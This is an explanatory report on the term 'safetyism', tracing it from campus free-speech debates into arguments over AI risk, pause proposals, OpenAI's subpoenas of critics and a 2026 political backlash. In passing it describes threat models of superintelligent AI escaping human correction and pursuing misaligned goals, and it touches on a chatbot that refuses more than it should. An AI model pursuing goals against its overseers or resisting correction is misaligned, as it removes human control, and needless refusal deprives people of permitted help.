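# Safetyism in AI: what the word means and who counts as a committed safetyist

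## Where the word "safetyism" came from, and the AI debate it entered

Safetyism is a usually disapproving word for treating safety as a value that overrides all others. Two American authors popularized it in 2018 to describe a culture they saw in universities, and people arguing about artificial intelligence later adopted it. In AI debates, a "safetyist" is someone who, in the speaker's opinion, puts preventing an AI catastrophe ahead of building AI quickly. The label has no settled definition. It is especially hard to apply to people such as Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, who have each warned publicly that AI could be catastrophic and also helped found a company to build it.

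### The campus meaning

Greg Lukianoff and Jonathan Haidt popularized the word "safetyism" in their book *The Coddling of the American Mind*, published in September 2018. Lukianoff is a lawyer who runs the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, and Haidt is a social psychologist at New York University. In The Saturday Evening Post's *The Safety Police* (2019), they define safetyism as a "culture or belief system in which safety has become a sacred value". People in such a culture are "unwilling to make trade-offs demanded by other practical and moral concerns", "no matter how unlikely or trivial the potential danger".

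People who hold a value sacred refuse to trade it for other goods, however much they would gain. Most safety rules don't treat safety this way. A government that sets a highway speed limit of 65 miles an hour instead of 25 accepts some deaths in exchange for shorter journeys, and most drivers would think a limit of 25 absurd.

For a campus case, take Truman State University in Missouri. By FIRE's account, a group of students and administrators there refused to recognize a club for animal rights and veganism, because its members might suffer "emotional" harm on meeting people hostile to veganism. The students who wanted the club presumably knew that some people dislike vegans. A small and speculative hurt still outweighed their freedom to organize, until FIRE intervened and the club got its recognition. (FIRE was a party to the dispute, so this is one side's telling.)

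In *The Untruth of Fragility*, the first chapter of their book, Lukianoff and Haidt (2018) call the steep fall in American child deaths "a very good thing", and they don't object to safety measures like car seats. They object to a later change in the meaning of "safety", which on some campuses grew to include emotional comfort. In 2014, for example, Oberlin College urged its faculty to use trigger warnings, which are notices that course material may upset people, to "show students that you care about their safety". Lukianoff and Haidt think the college was really talking about feelings. They call this kind of change "concept creep", a term borrowed from the psychologist Nick Haslam for the way words like "trauma" and "bullying" come to cover milder cases and new kinds of case.

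They also claim that overprotection produces the weakness it was supposed to prevent. Their analogy is peanut allergy. In a study published in 2015, researchers told the parents of half of 640 high-risk infants to keep them away from peanuts, and gave the other parents a peanut snack to feed their children at least three times a week. At age five, 17% of the first group had a peanut allergy, against 3% of the second. Lukianoff and Haidt think young minds, like immune systems, need small doses of stress to develop. But the study was about allergies, so it can't show whether an upsetting lecture affects a student the way a peanut affects an infant.

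In the acknowledgements of *The Coddling*, Lukianoff and Haidt credit Pamela Paresky with "coining the term". She was Lukianoff's chief research officer at FIRE and edited the entire book. The 2018 book grew out of a 2015 essay in The Atlantic with the same title, but the word "safetyism" does not appear in the essay. Lukianoff and Haidt (2015) wrote instead of "vindictive protectiveness", because the movement they described wanted to punish anyone who interfered with the protection of students, even by accident. The 2018 definition does not include punishment. Under it, a person can be a safetyist without wishing harm on anybody, so long as safety is the one thing that person will not compromise on.

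### Whether the thing exists

Critics doubted from the start that the book described anything real or important. John Warner, who writes for Inside Higher Ed, titled one column "Safetyism Was Never Real". In a 2020 article for the same outlet, which Jocelyn Davis quotes in her newsletter, he pointed to the fragility of the food supply, the health-care system and the economy, and wrote that "precarity has always been a far greater threat than safetyism". Precarity here means having no secure hold on the basics of life. This claim is milder than the column's title because it ranks safetyism as the lesser threat without denying that it exists.

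In a September 2018 review for The Guardian, Moira Weigel objected to who was making the argument. She saw the authors as members of a liberal elite, themselves free from discrimination, telling young people that the crises which moved them to act were "all in their heads". She also suggested that the authors had a safe space of their own in the circuit of TED talks and think tanks. A later column in Inside Higher Ed was more conciliatory. Its author thought both camps wanted civility and respect on campus but disagreed about whether respect should run in every direction or only upward, toward authority.

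Part of this criticism overlooks what Lukianoff and Haidt wrote. In a passage that Heterodox Academy quotes, they grant that most kids "don't have easy, pampered childhoods" and that their economic prospects are uncertain. In a Saturday Evening Post article, they add that most students are not fragile and that most university presidents privately reject safetyism. These concessions partly answer Weigel, but they also make it unclear who does hold safety sacred. The article puts much of the blame on administrators who overreact because they fear lawsuits and bad publicity. An administrator who cancels an event to avoid a lawsuit, though, is making a calculated trade-off. That is bad for free speech, but it doesn't obviously show that the administrator holds safety sacred.

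The essayist Freddie deBoer, himself on the left, disagreed with the critics. He argued that safetyism is real, that liberal culture enforces it more zealously than any other value, and that people left of center seem unwilling to admit the change. He took the American Civil Liberties Union's loss of interest in its old commitments as a sign of that change.

The available survey evidence covers only part of the theory. Lukianoff and Haidt traced safetyist beliefs to cognitive distortions, which are errors of reasoning that some therapists teach patients to notice, such as taking a feeling as proof of a fact. *Cognitive distortions linked to safetyism beliefs, support for trigger warnings* (Sanchez, 2022) describes the first empirical test of this link in students. Jared Celniker and three colleagues surveyed 786 adults from a participant pool at the University of California, Irvine, who took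 part online for course credit. Participants reported how often they engaged in ten common distortions and answered questions about trigger warnings, whether words can harm, and "safetyism-inspired" beliefs, such as that emotional pain is dangerous or that speech can be violence.

People who reported more distortions held the safetyism-inspired beliefs more strongly, even after the researchers accounted for resilience and analytic thinking. Celniker's team cautioned that the distortions might cause the beliefs, the beliefs might cause the distortions, or something else might cause both. Distorted thinking might also go with extreme beliefs of any kind. The team created its measure of safetyism-inspired beliefs for this study.

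For the size of such effects, the better guide is a larger survey of a neighboring belief. In 2026 Pratt, Jones and colleagues, in *The words can harm scale*, gave 956 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, sex and ethnicity, a ten-item questionnaire that Celniker's team had also used. It measures the belief that words can do lasting psychological damage, on a scale that runs up to 100, with 50 as neutral. These are some of the correlations they found, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one:

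| Compared with the belief that words can harm | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Support for top-down censorship | 0.52 |
| Empathy (self-rated) | 0.32 |
| Liberal politics | 0.29 |
| Being female | 0.19 |
| Age | −0.10 |

The age results fit poorly with the idea of a coddled generation. Younger people hold the belief more strongly, but a correlation of −0.10 means that age accounts for only about 1% of the variation. The average score among adults of all ages was almost 60, on the believing side of neutral. Black participants scored about 11 points higher than white participants. Pratt and colleagues had expected stronger belief in groups more often targeted by derogatory speech, because of their members' experiences. That fits Weigel's objection at least as well as a theory of distorted thinking.

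Neither survey measures the central part of the definition, the refusal to trade safety for other values. Someone can believe that words do harm and still think open discussion in a seminar is worth that harm. The censorship figure comes closest, since it shows that people who fear harmful speech are more willing to restrict speech. But a value is sacred only if someone would give up anything for it, and a willingness to restrict speech doesn't show that. So the evidence supports a cluster of beliefs about emotional harm, but leaves open how many people, if any, are safetyists in the strict sense.

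The word's meaning has meanwhile broadened. *Public discourse and wilful incommensurability*, an academic article on free speech, distinguishes two kinds of safetyism and classes the campus phenomenon as the "expressive" kind. A columnist in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) objected that critics now use the term against any attention to safety, and had seen them mock padded playground equipment and school crossing guards. People in the AI debate therefore took up a word that has a strict definition but a very loose everyday use.

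### The AI debate in outline

AI safety is the research and policy work that aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Arguments about safetyists mostly concern catastrophic harm. The largest risks of this kind are existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. People count AI among them chiefly because of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. The basic worry is that people might be unable to correct or stop such a system if it pursued something they did not want.

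Three groups matter most for what follows. Michel Justen describes them in *A guide to the AI tribes*, a talk for new AI journalists. He discloses that his employer gets money from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation with a large role in the debate.

The **rationalist community** is the group of people around LessWrong, an online forum about clear thinking where many arguments about AI risk first took shape. It grew from the blog of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who now wants AI development to stop. But in 1998 he declared that his provisional meaning of life was to reach the "Singularity" (the point where machine intelligence begins to grow rapidly) as fast as possible.

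**Effective altruism**, or EA, is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. It began among philosophers in Oxford and has focused on extreme poverty from the start. Over time, many of its leading thinkers came to give weight to the lives of future people, and they began to treat extinction as a more important problem because it would prevent all of those lives.

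**Accelerationists** want AI developed as fast as possible. Their online movement, "effective accelerationism" or e/acc, emerged on Twitter in late 2022. Its anonymous founder described technological growth as following the "will of the universe". Investors such as Marc Andreessen popularized a plainer version, arguing that delaying AI means people die whom it could have saved, and that regulation gives power to governments and established companies.

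These groups overlapped and dealt with one another well before the public took notice, when the argument was still mostly among people who read the same forums. In 2010 Yudkowsky introduced two founders of DeepMind, later Google's main AI laboratory, to Peter Thiel, who became the company's first major investor. Open Philanthropy, the main funder associated with EA, was skeptical of AI risk at first but made the subject an official focus in 2016. By Justen's count, it has since put more than $530 million into work on it.

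OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 ended that, and the more capable GPT-4 followed in March 2023. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky replied in TIME magazine that a pause was too little and "we need to shut it all down". In May the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent scientists in the field, signed it. So did Altman of OpenAI, Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whose companies continued to train the world's most capable models.

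The backlash came from two sides. Researchers who study bias and unfairness in AI systems asked why speculative disasters were getting more attention than harms already happening. Accelerationists called the extinction talk a doomsday fantasy and suspected the big companies of using it to win regulations that would hold back smaller rivals.

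## What people mean by "safetyist" in arguments about AI

By 2023 critics of the AI safety movement had borrowed Lukianoff and Haidt's word, and it soon took on several meanings. Some writers use it to mean an irrational creed, and some conservatives use it for any kind of liberal caution. People close to the movement use it more neutrally, as a name for one side in the AI debate. Others reject the label, or the choice between sides that it seems to imply.

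### A creed that blocks progress

Hobart and Huber (2023) published "Against Safetyism" in the online magazine Pirate Wires in April, a few weeks after the open letter asking for a pause. Byrne Hobart writes a newsletter on finance and technology, and Tobias Huber is a writer and tech founder. In the opening, which RealClearBooks also published under the same title, they challenge two famous thought experiments. The "paperclip maximizer" is an AI that destroys humanity while pursuing its only goal, making paperclips. "Roko's basilisk" is an imagined future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist and didn't help to build it.

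Hobart and Huber think these scenarios rest on "questionable" assumptions, many of which treat AI as though it were human. They give as examples the assumptions that engineers can't build safety measures into AI, that nobody can contain it, that it will be subject to natural selection, and that a superintelligent AI will "invariably turn evil".

Worried people make a slightly different argument. Häggström (2024) gives a standard version in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*. He argues that unless developers make sure a very capable AI's goals match human values, it may end up with other goals and put those first. This could go badly even if the AI isn't evil. Häggström doesn't think safety measures are impossible, but he thinks no one has yet come up with a convincing plan.

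In their 2024 book *Boom*, Hobart and Huber treat the AI case as one example of a wider attitude. A passage in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day…* (2025) groups "AI safetyism" with opposition to nuclear power, fracking and space exploration, and suggests that it could itself become an existential risk by slowing AI. This use of the word is no longer about students and their feelings, but it keeps the 2018 accusation that some people won't weigh safety against anything else.

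Mike Solana, who runs Pirate Wires, was more careful in his introduction to the 2023 essay. He denied being "a blind accelerationist", called work on AI "as dangerous as it is important" and wrote that concern is generally justified. He dismissed complaints about "racist computers" and chatbots that break up marriages, as well as talk of firebombing data centers. He then wrote that "the philosophy of Safetyism" was perhaps "more dangerous than any of the field's most existential concerns". So Solana thinks a person can worry about AI without being a safetyist, but he doesn't explain how to tell when worry has become safetyism.

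### Liberal caution in general

Some conservatives use the word much more broadly. *Beyond Safetyism*, published in American Affairs in August 2025, tries to explain why so many on the American right opposed regulating AI. Earlier that year, some Republicans had proposed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and only a revolt by social conservatives and defenders of states' rights stopped them. *Beyond Safetyism* traces the hostility to regulation to "Biden-era safetyism". It argues that the pandemic taught conservatives to associate Democrats with fear and weakness, and that President Biden's executive order on AI looked to them like another example.

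The author's category of "Liberal Safetyism" includes warnings of extinction, which reminded conservatives of climate activism, and "equity risk", the author's name for the worry that algorithms will discriminate against marginalized groups. One example is a Colorado law that requires companies to assess the impact of AI they use in significant hiring and advertising decisions. The category groups people who worry about extinction with people who worry about biased hiring software because their tone is similar, though they often have little to do with each other.

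But the author doesn't oppose regulation. The article proposes keeping AI away from children until it meets design standards that stop it from exploiting their developing minds and emotions, and many of its pages are about students who cheat and people who fall in love with chatbots. The author doesn't dismiss the risk of extinction, and says only that experts disagree about it and that lawmakers should start with harms they can measure. Someone can reject safetyism in this sense and still want stricter rules for chatbots than AI companies would like.

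The comparison with the pandemic came up again in September 2026 in the online magazine UnHerd. In *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, the writer Michael Lind (2026) argues that existing laws, with some changes, can handle any threat from AI. He thinks governments should regulate the uses of AI in medicine, commerce or defense, because "there is no 'one' AI". As support, he cites a surprising agreement between President Trump and Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Biden. He overstates this agreement. Khan did write that AI companies have no exemption from current law, but in the post Lind quotes, she added that officials "can and must pursue any new efforts".

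### A neutral name for one side

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician whose sympathies lie with the AI safety side, writes of "AI safetyists" without any scorn. He means people who work on the risk that AI will escape human control, and he contrasts them with "AI ethicists", who work on problems such as bias, deepfakes, privacy and energy use. The two groups are not on good terms. Häggström says that the safetyists he talks to almost never complain about the ethicists' actual work, only about their insistence that talk of extinction ought to stop. He had expected to find each side telling the other to be quiet, but found that such calls came overwhelmingly from the ethicists. (He is open about which side he belongs to.)

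People on the forums where many of these arguments began use the word in much the same way. They might ask whether OpenAI would really move a dedicated safetyist off safety work, or describe the whole debate as a conflict between safetyists and developers. Here the word describes someone's priorities or allegiance, not whether they are right. "Dedicated" also suggests that some safetyists are more committed than others. People who use the word in the hostile sense don't make that distinction, because their objection is that all safetyists are too committed.

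### People who refuse the label

Jason Crawford writes Roots of Progress, a newsletter in favor of technological progress. In the comments under one of his posts on AI, a reader wrote that "all the AI safetyists believe in a centralized approach". Crawford had already agreed that centralizing control of AI or pausing its development would be bad, but he wanted serious work on safety. He wrote that he did not consider himself to be on the "safetyist" side, and that there was "a false dichotomy between safetyism and anti-safetyism".

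Crawford's example was nuclear power. He credits containment units and other safety engineering with helping to prevent casualties in the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. He criticizes the American system of reviewing and approving reactors for giving regulators no incentive to balance costs against benefits. He would like AI to have safety engineering without that kind of regulation. By this standard, a safety measure should be judged by its costs and benefits, and the label "safetyist" or its opposite doesn't help much with that.

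In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, Helen Toner (2025), a former member of OpenAI's board, describes critics who place AI safety in a tradition of "safetyists" opposed to all risk-taking, "cost-benefit be damned". She thinks these critics misjudge the AI safety crowd. The people she knows in it adopt new technology early and like bets with a small chance of a huge payoff.

Toner thinks the critics are reacting to something real, though, and borrows a better name for it from Virginia Postrel's 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies*. Postrel contrasted "dynamism", a world of constant creation and competition, with "stasis", where stability and control come first. Toner sees stasis in the common assumption that it's safer to have only a few leading AI projects, and in a short-lived 2023 push to make companies get a license before training the most advanced models. But she doesn't think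 AI safety is inherently like this, and she points out that an AI takeover would end dynamism too.

Her version of the charge is easier to check, because support for licensing is usually on record and we can't directly observe whether someone holds safety sacred. It also shows why the claim about "all the AI safetyists" is wrong, since a person can fear extinction and still oppose central control.

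### Doomers, decels and AI safety advocates

The movement's names for itself haven't lasted. According to Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, members first called their cause "AI safety", until people concerned with lesser risks than extinction took up the phrase. They switched to "AI alignment", meaning the work of making an AI's goals match human values, but lost that name too. Yudkowsky then tried "AI Notkilleveryoneism", which did not catch on. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, a researcher in the field recalls a colleague who worked on alignment but not on "that crazy safety stuff", and suspects the colleague might have said the opposite five years earlier.

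That left "doomer", which opponents coined. Landau-Taylor, himself a critic, apologizes for using it. He says many of the people it refers to find it somewhat offensive, though some have adopted it for lack of a better word. "Decel", short for "decelerationist", is an insult accelerationists use for anyone who wants to slow technology down.

| Word | Who mostly uses it | What it implies | Who accepts it |
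|---|---|---|---|
| Safetyist | Critics, and some people close to the movement | Preventing catastrophe comes before speed; from critics, also that this is irrational | Some insiders |
| Doomer | Opponents, officials and journalists | AI will probably kill or disempower humanity | Some, for want of a better word |
| Decel | Accelerationists | Progress should slow down, and only a fool would want that | Few, if any |
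| AI safety advocate | Advocates themselves and journalists | AI could do serious harm, of whatever kind | Most, though some have moved to other names |

These words don't always apply to the same people. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% is hardly a doomer, but might well think that 5% is enough to put prevention first. Someone else might be sure that AI will kill everyone and that no one can stop it, and so see no point in slowing down. The psychologist Steven Pinker likewise separates "AI safety" from "AI doom" in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker 2026).

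After OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, people used such labels to explain a decision that no outsider understood. Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence* described a board containing "doomers", opposed by accelerationists. *The ideologies fighting for the soul (and future) of AI* describes the same split as one of the loudest explanations to circulate while the board gave no satisfying reason. Toner, who was on that board, was still denying in 2025 that she had fired Altman as part of a "safetyist plot". She wrote that the board fired him because he was "not consistently candid".

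The meanings of "safetyist" differ enough that a person can fit one and not another. Dana, an invented example, wants companies to make their chatbots refuse racist jokes, but she has never worried that AI might kill everyone.

The writer in American Affairs would probably count her as a safetyist, since her cause is "equity risk". Solana would dismiss her complaint as another one about "racist computers", but he might not call it Safetyism. The passage from *Boom* is about an obsession with "alignment", which seems to exclude her, though many engineers would call training a chatbot to refuse racist jokes a kind of alignment. Häggström would call her an AI ethicist and not a safetyist. Crawford would presumably ask how many harmless jokes the chatbot would also refuse. She is not a committed safetyist as this report uses the term, because she doesn't believe in the risk that a safetyist puts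 first.

Suppose Dana has a brother who worries deeply about human extinction but doesn't care what jokes a chatbot tells. Häggström would call him a safetyist at once. Many accelerationists would see little difference between him and Dana, if *“Alignment” and “Safety”* is right that accelerationists take safety people and ethicists for the same group.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

Mixing people up like this has consequences when lawyers and politicians do it. In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy served a subpoena from OpenAI on Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode. Encode, a nonprofit with three full-time employees, had worked on SB 53, a California bill on AI safety. The bill became law that September and requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state.

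OpenAI issued the subpoena in a lawsuit Elon Musk had brought over the company's turn away from its nonprofit origins. Calvin made his account public in October, and Goldman (2025) then reported it in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*. Calvin said that OpenAI had demanded all his private communications about SB 53 and was using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics and "imply that Elon is behind all of them". He said Musk did not fund Encode, and Encode handed over nothing.

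*These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of a watchdog group called the Midas Project, was also subpoenaed. He found out when a man knocked on his door on August 19. Johnston said he would gladly have answered a question about Musk's money with "man I wish". By his account, OpenAI wanted, in effect, a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the company's restructuring.

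OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered that subpoenas are a normal way to gather information in a lawsuit. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments and, Kwon said, had not "fully disclosed" its funding. OpenAI wanted to know whether its commercial rivals were working with Encode. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, Kwon also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 and said it had only sent comments on harmonizing the bill with other standards.

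The brief gave OpenAI some reason to ask about Musk, but it's harder to see why the company needed Calvin's messages about a state bill. Even Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great", and said he was possibly risking his whole career by saying so.

At least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI received subpoenas, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). Not all were AI safety groups. The San Francisco Foundation is a philanthropy, and its dispute with OpenAI was over what happens to assets the company had built up for a charitable purpose. Groups with different complaints therefore faced the same suspicion that a rival billionaire was behind them. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI failed in May 2026, when a jury found that he had filed too late and the judge agreed, as OPB reported in *Jury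 sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Because the verdict was about a deadline, it did not establish who funded OpenAI's critics.

### The backlash of September 2026

A year later the labels reached the White House. On September 8, 2026, Anthropic employee Jacob Coxon announced his resignation and warned about the dangers of AI in a thread that drew more than 170 million views. Amodei, Altman and Musk then endorsed the idea of "pacing" AI development so that models would remain under human control.

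President Trump replied on September 14 in a series of posts that listed fears of AI among the "hoaxes" against him, along with the Russia investigation and his impeachments. Basu (2026) notes in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump's allies in Silicon Valley had already encouraged this view. His adviser David Sacks had been attacking a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", and Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the latest warnings were a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation.

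The Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from an ideology that is "pretty dystopian". Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, described an effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy. By September 24 the campaign had extended to Amodei, whom Trump's allies were presenting as the embodiment of "doomerism", according to Curi and Caputo (2026) in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. But Amodei has never identified as an effective altruist, as Scribner (2026) points out in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*.

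In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, published by Model Republic, Johnston (2026) used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts pushing the attacks. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", and arguing that existing liability law makes regulation unnecessary. All nine had appeared before September, and each spiked right after Coxon resigned.

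Johnston traced much of the activity to an overlapping set of accounts with ties to the AI industry and the White House. They included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Leading The Future, an industry-affiliated political group. He also found active accounts with no known industry ties, and a few from people on the left who dismiss safety fears as industry hype.

This is decent evidence that people with money at stake amplified the backlash, but weaker evidence that anyone coordinated it. Opponents of regulation had an obvious reason to post more in a week when AI risk was all over the news, so one would expect a sudden spike whether or not they were following a plan. A comparison with accounts that support regulation would have helped, since their posts presumably spiked too. The article's byline also matches the name of the Midas Project's founder, so readers should probably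 treat the article as one side's account.

It's unclear whether the labels worked. Johnston thinks the campaign succeeded in many ways, and points to politicians who took up its arguments. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that hostility to AI seemed to grow after the campaign began, and cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Both could be right, because the campaign may have persuaded officials, or given them political cover, while the public kept worrying.

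### Who pays for the movement

Some of the critics' complaints about money are worth considering regardless of the "psyop" theory. Sacks argues that groups linked to effective altruism are pushing for regulation that would handicap the United States against its competitors. Landau-Taylor gave a more detailed account of the funding a year earlier. In 2017 Open Philanthropy directed $30 million to OpenAI, and Holden Karnofsky, one of the foundation's leaders, got a seat on OpenAI's board. Karnofsky's wife is Daniela Amodei, who later left OpenAI with her brother Dario to found Anthropic.

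In 2023 the foundation gave $10.5 million for work on AI governance to RAND, a research institute with close ties to the American government. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, was a longtime effective altruist. In 2024 the foundation directed about $15 million more to small AI policy groups, which Landau-Taylor says increasingly help to write legislation. The foundation has also funded an AI company, and one of its leaders was married to a founder of another, and reporters would look hard at all these ties in any other industry.

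But critics interpret these ties differently. Sacks thinks the money slows American AI, while Landau-Taylor thinks the movement has sped AI up by persuading ambitious people that superintelligence was possible and then helping to fund them. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, wants AI development stopped and complains that effective altruists have grown too close to the companies to stop it. In *AI Safety, Explained*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026), who also criticizes the industry, suspected a "coordinated effort" to publicize Coxon's resignation.

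Johnston grants that well-funded groups are trying hard to reach the public about AI risk and that "any powerful interest group deserves skepticism", but he replies that the other side also has funders, and that they have a more direct stake in the outcome.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Scott Alexander (2026), a prominent rationalist blogger, answers the broader suspicion that somebody manufactured the fear. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics without company ties. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted safety research to get more priority. Worried researchers may have been more likely to respond, but it would be strange for a manufactured scare to have reached that many academics. The survey doesn't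 test Sacks's narrower complaint that a few funders have too much influence over particular bills. Checking that would require comparing the grants with the legislation.

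## Whether concern about AI catastrophe is safetyism in the original sense

Critics who call AI safety advocates "safetyists" seldom explain why a word from campus disputes fits them. Their argument would presumably go like this:

1. Safetyism is the refusal to trade safety against other goods.
2. AI safety advocates refuse to make such trades.
3. Therefore, AI safety advocates are safetyists in the 2018 sense.

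The first premise is close to Lukianoff and Haidt's definition, though they add that a safetyist doesn't care how small or unlikely the danger is. Human extinction would not be a small danger, so for AI the question is whether an advocate cares how unlikely it is. One could ask the advocate how large a benefit would justify some risk, or how low the risk would have to be for them to drop their objection. Someone who can name a threshold, even a very strict one, doesn't hold safety sacred.

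The second premise is harder to judge because the advocates disagree with one another. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that there is "no single text that unifies the AI safety community". So the evidence has to come from what particular people have said.

### Signs of a refusal to trade

Matthew Barnett, who co-founded the AI startup Mechanize and still considers himself an effective altruist, has made this accusation almost word for word. He wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that slowing AI down seemed to have become a "sacred" value and united much of the community more strongly than its other values did. As a small piece of evidence, he said that a prominent member had publicly called him a "sellout and traitor" for starting his company.

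Barnett had worked at a research group with safety-minded funders, and some of those who replied to him said they were angry because they suspected him of using what he learned there to speed AI up. He denied any meaningful use of the earlier work, and several people in the thread took his side. People do tend to get angry when someone offers to trade away what they hold sacred, but this quarrel was about loyalty, so it doesn't show whether either side would accept faster AI in exchange for other benefits.

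Calls for a ban are better evidence of safetyism. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought AI risk to a wide audience, describes some in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares want a treaty with no end date that bans advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it and research into better algorithms worldwide. Others think even a 1-in-10 chance of annihilation would justify an indefinite moratorium.

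These are drastic demands, but Yudkowsky and Soares think that superintelligence built any time soon would almost certainly kill everyone. Given that belief, they are not refusing a trade-off, because nobody would live to enjoy the benefits. Bostrom notes that they nevertheless seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a presumably very long delay. A person who objects to a 1-in-10 chance of extinction might also accept a 1-in-10,000 chance.

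A demand for proof that AI is safe comes closer to safetyism if the person making it means "proof" literally. Nobody can prove that an airplane will never crash, so the same demand would have kept every airplane on the ground. But developers could in principle meet a demand for strong evidence that the risk is below a stated level.

Other advocates do say which tradeoffs they would accept. The campaign essay *Keep The Future Human* argues for keeping "the Gate" closed to superintelligence and to full artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever people can). But it also argues that companies should go on building narrower and more passive systems, from which it predicts "huge utility". In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), published on the same forum where Barnett complained, Damon Binder was surprised to find that accepting a risk of a few percent could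 easily be "a rational gamble for humanity".

### Counting every future life

Bostrom's 2003 article "Astronomical Waste" shows how someone can make trade-offs and still appear to refuse them. He began with the losses from delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10 trillion stars. If each could support 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than 10 trillion possible lives.

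Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, so the delays people could realistically cause, which last for years or decades, would lose only a tiny fraction of the future, whereas extinction would lose all of it. Since 1% of a billion years is 10 million years, he concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. His calculation assumes the utilitarian aim of maximizing total well-being, with a life counting the same whether someone lives it now or a million years from now.

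By the same arithmetic, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts existential risk by about one in a billion. Nobody can measure a change that small. Someone who reasons this way will support almost any pause that seems to help, and opponents will find it hard to distinguish this person from someone who treats safety as sacred.

The difference would still show in some cases. This utilitarian should oppose a pause that would raise the risk by giving the lead to a more reckless developer. She should accept some danger from AI if AI reduced the danger of nuclear war or engineered pandemics by more. She should also reject a permanent ban if it ended humanity's chance of a much larger future, because Bostrom counts a drastic and permanent loss of potential as an existential catastrophe too.

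Critics can still fairly object that, under this view, the interests of people alive today count but are in practice always outweighed. That may be a good reason to reject the moral theory, but it isn't the mistake Lukianoff and Haidt described.

### Counting only people now alive

The case for delay doesn't depend on future generations. Suppose advanced AI would either prevent every death from the day it arrived or kill everyone at once. About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, so about 0.7% of the population would die during a one-year delay. The delay would save as many lives as it lost, on average, if it cut the risk of extinction by about 0.7 percentage points.

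To be more exact, let *d* be the share of people who die during the year, *p* the risk of launching now and *q* the risk of launching a year later. A person alive today survives with probability 1 − *p* if the launch is now, and (1 − *d*)(1 − *q*) if it is next year. Waiting is better when

*p* − *q* > *d*(1 − *q*).

If *q* is close to zero, the year of waiting has to reduce the risk by about 0.7 percentage points. If *q* is 50%, it has to reduce the risk by only half as much, because half of the people who died while waiting would have died in the launch anyway.

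The example assumes that AI would save everyone immediately, that a catastrophe would kill everyone, and that a death at 90 is as bad as a death at nine. It also leaves out people who aren't born yet. If AI prevented only half of all deaths, a year's delay would cause half as many deaths, and the break-even point would also fall by half, to a little under 0.4 percentage points.

Two people with the same values could disagree completely about a pause because they start with different estimates of the risk of extinction. Someone who puts the risk at 10% should want to wait a year if safety work in that time would remove about a fifteenth of it. If they put it at 0.5%, they shouldn't want to wait at all, since even removing the whole risk wouldn't make up for the deaths during the delay.

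### Bostrom's case for haste

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom also considers only the interests of people now alive, and he mostly favors developing superintelligence quickly. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, since 170,000 people already die every day.

In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live, and superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out to about 1,400 years. Launching it at once raises life expectancy if the risk *x* of killing everyone satisfies (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so the risk must be below about 97%. This doesn't mean that a 97% risk is acceptable, and the limit is that high mostly because the model assumes 1,400 years of life. If AI gave people 60 years instead, the limit would be 33%.

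A second model lets people wait while safety research makes AI less dangerous. These are some of the best waiting times, as the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives them:
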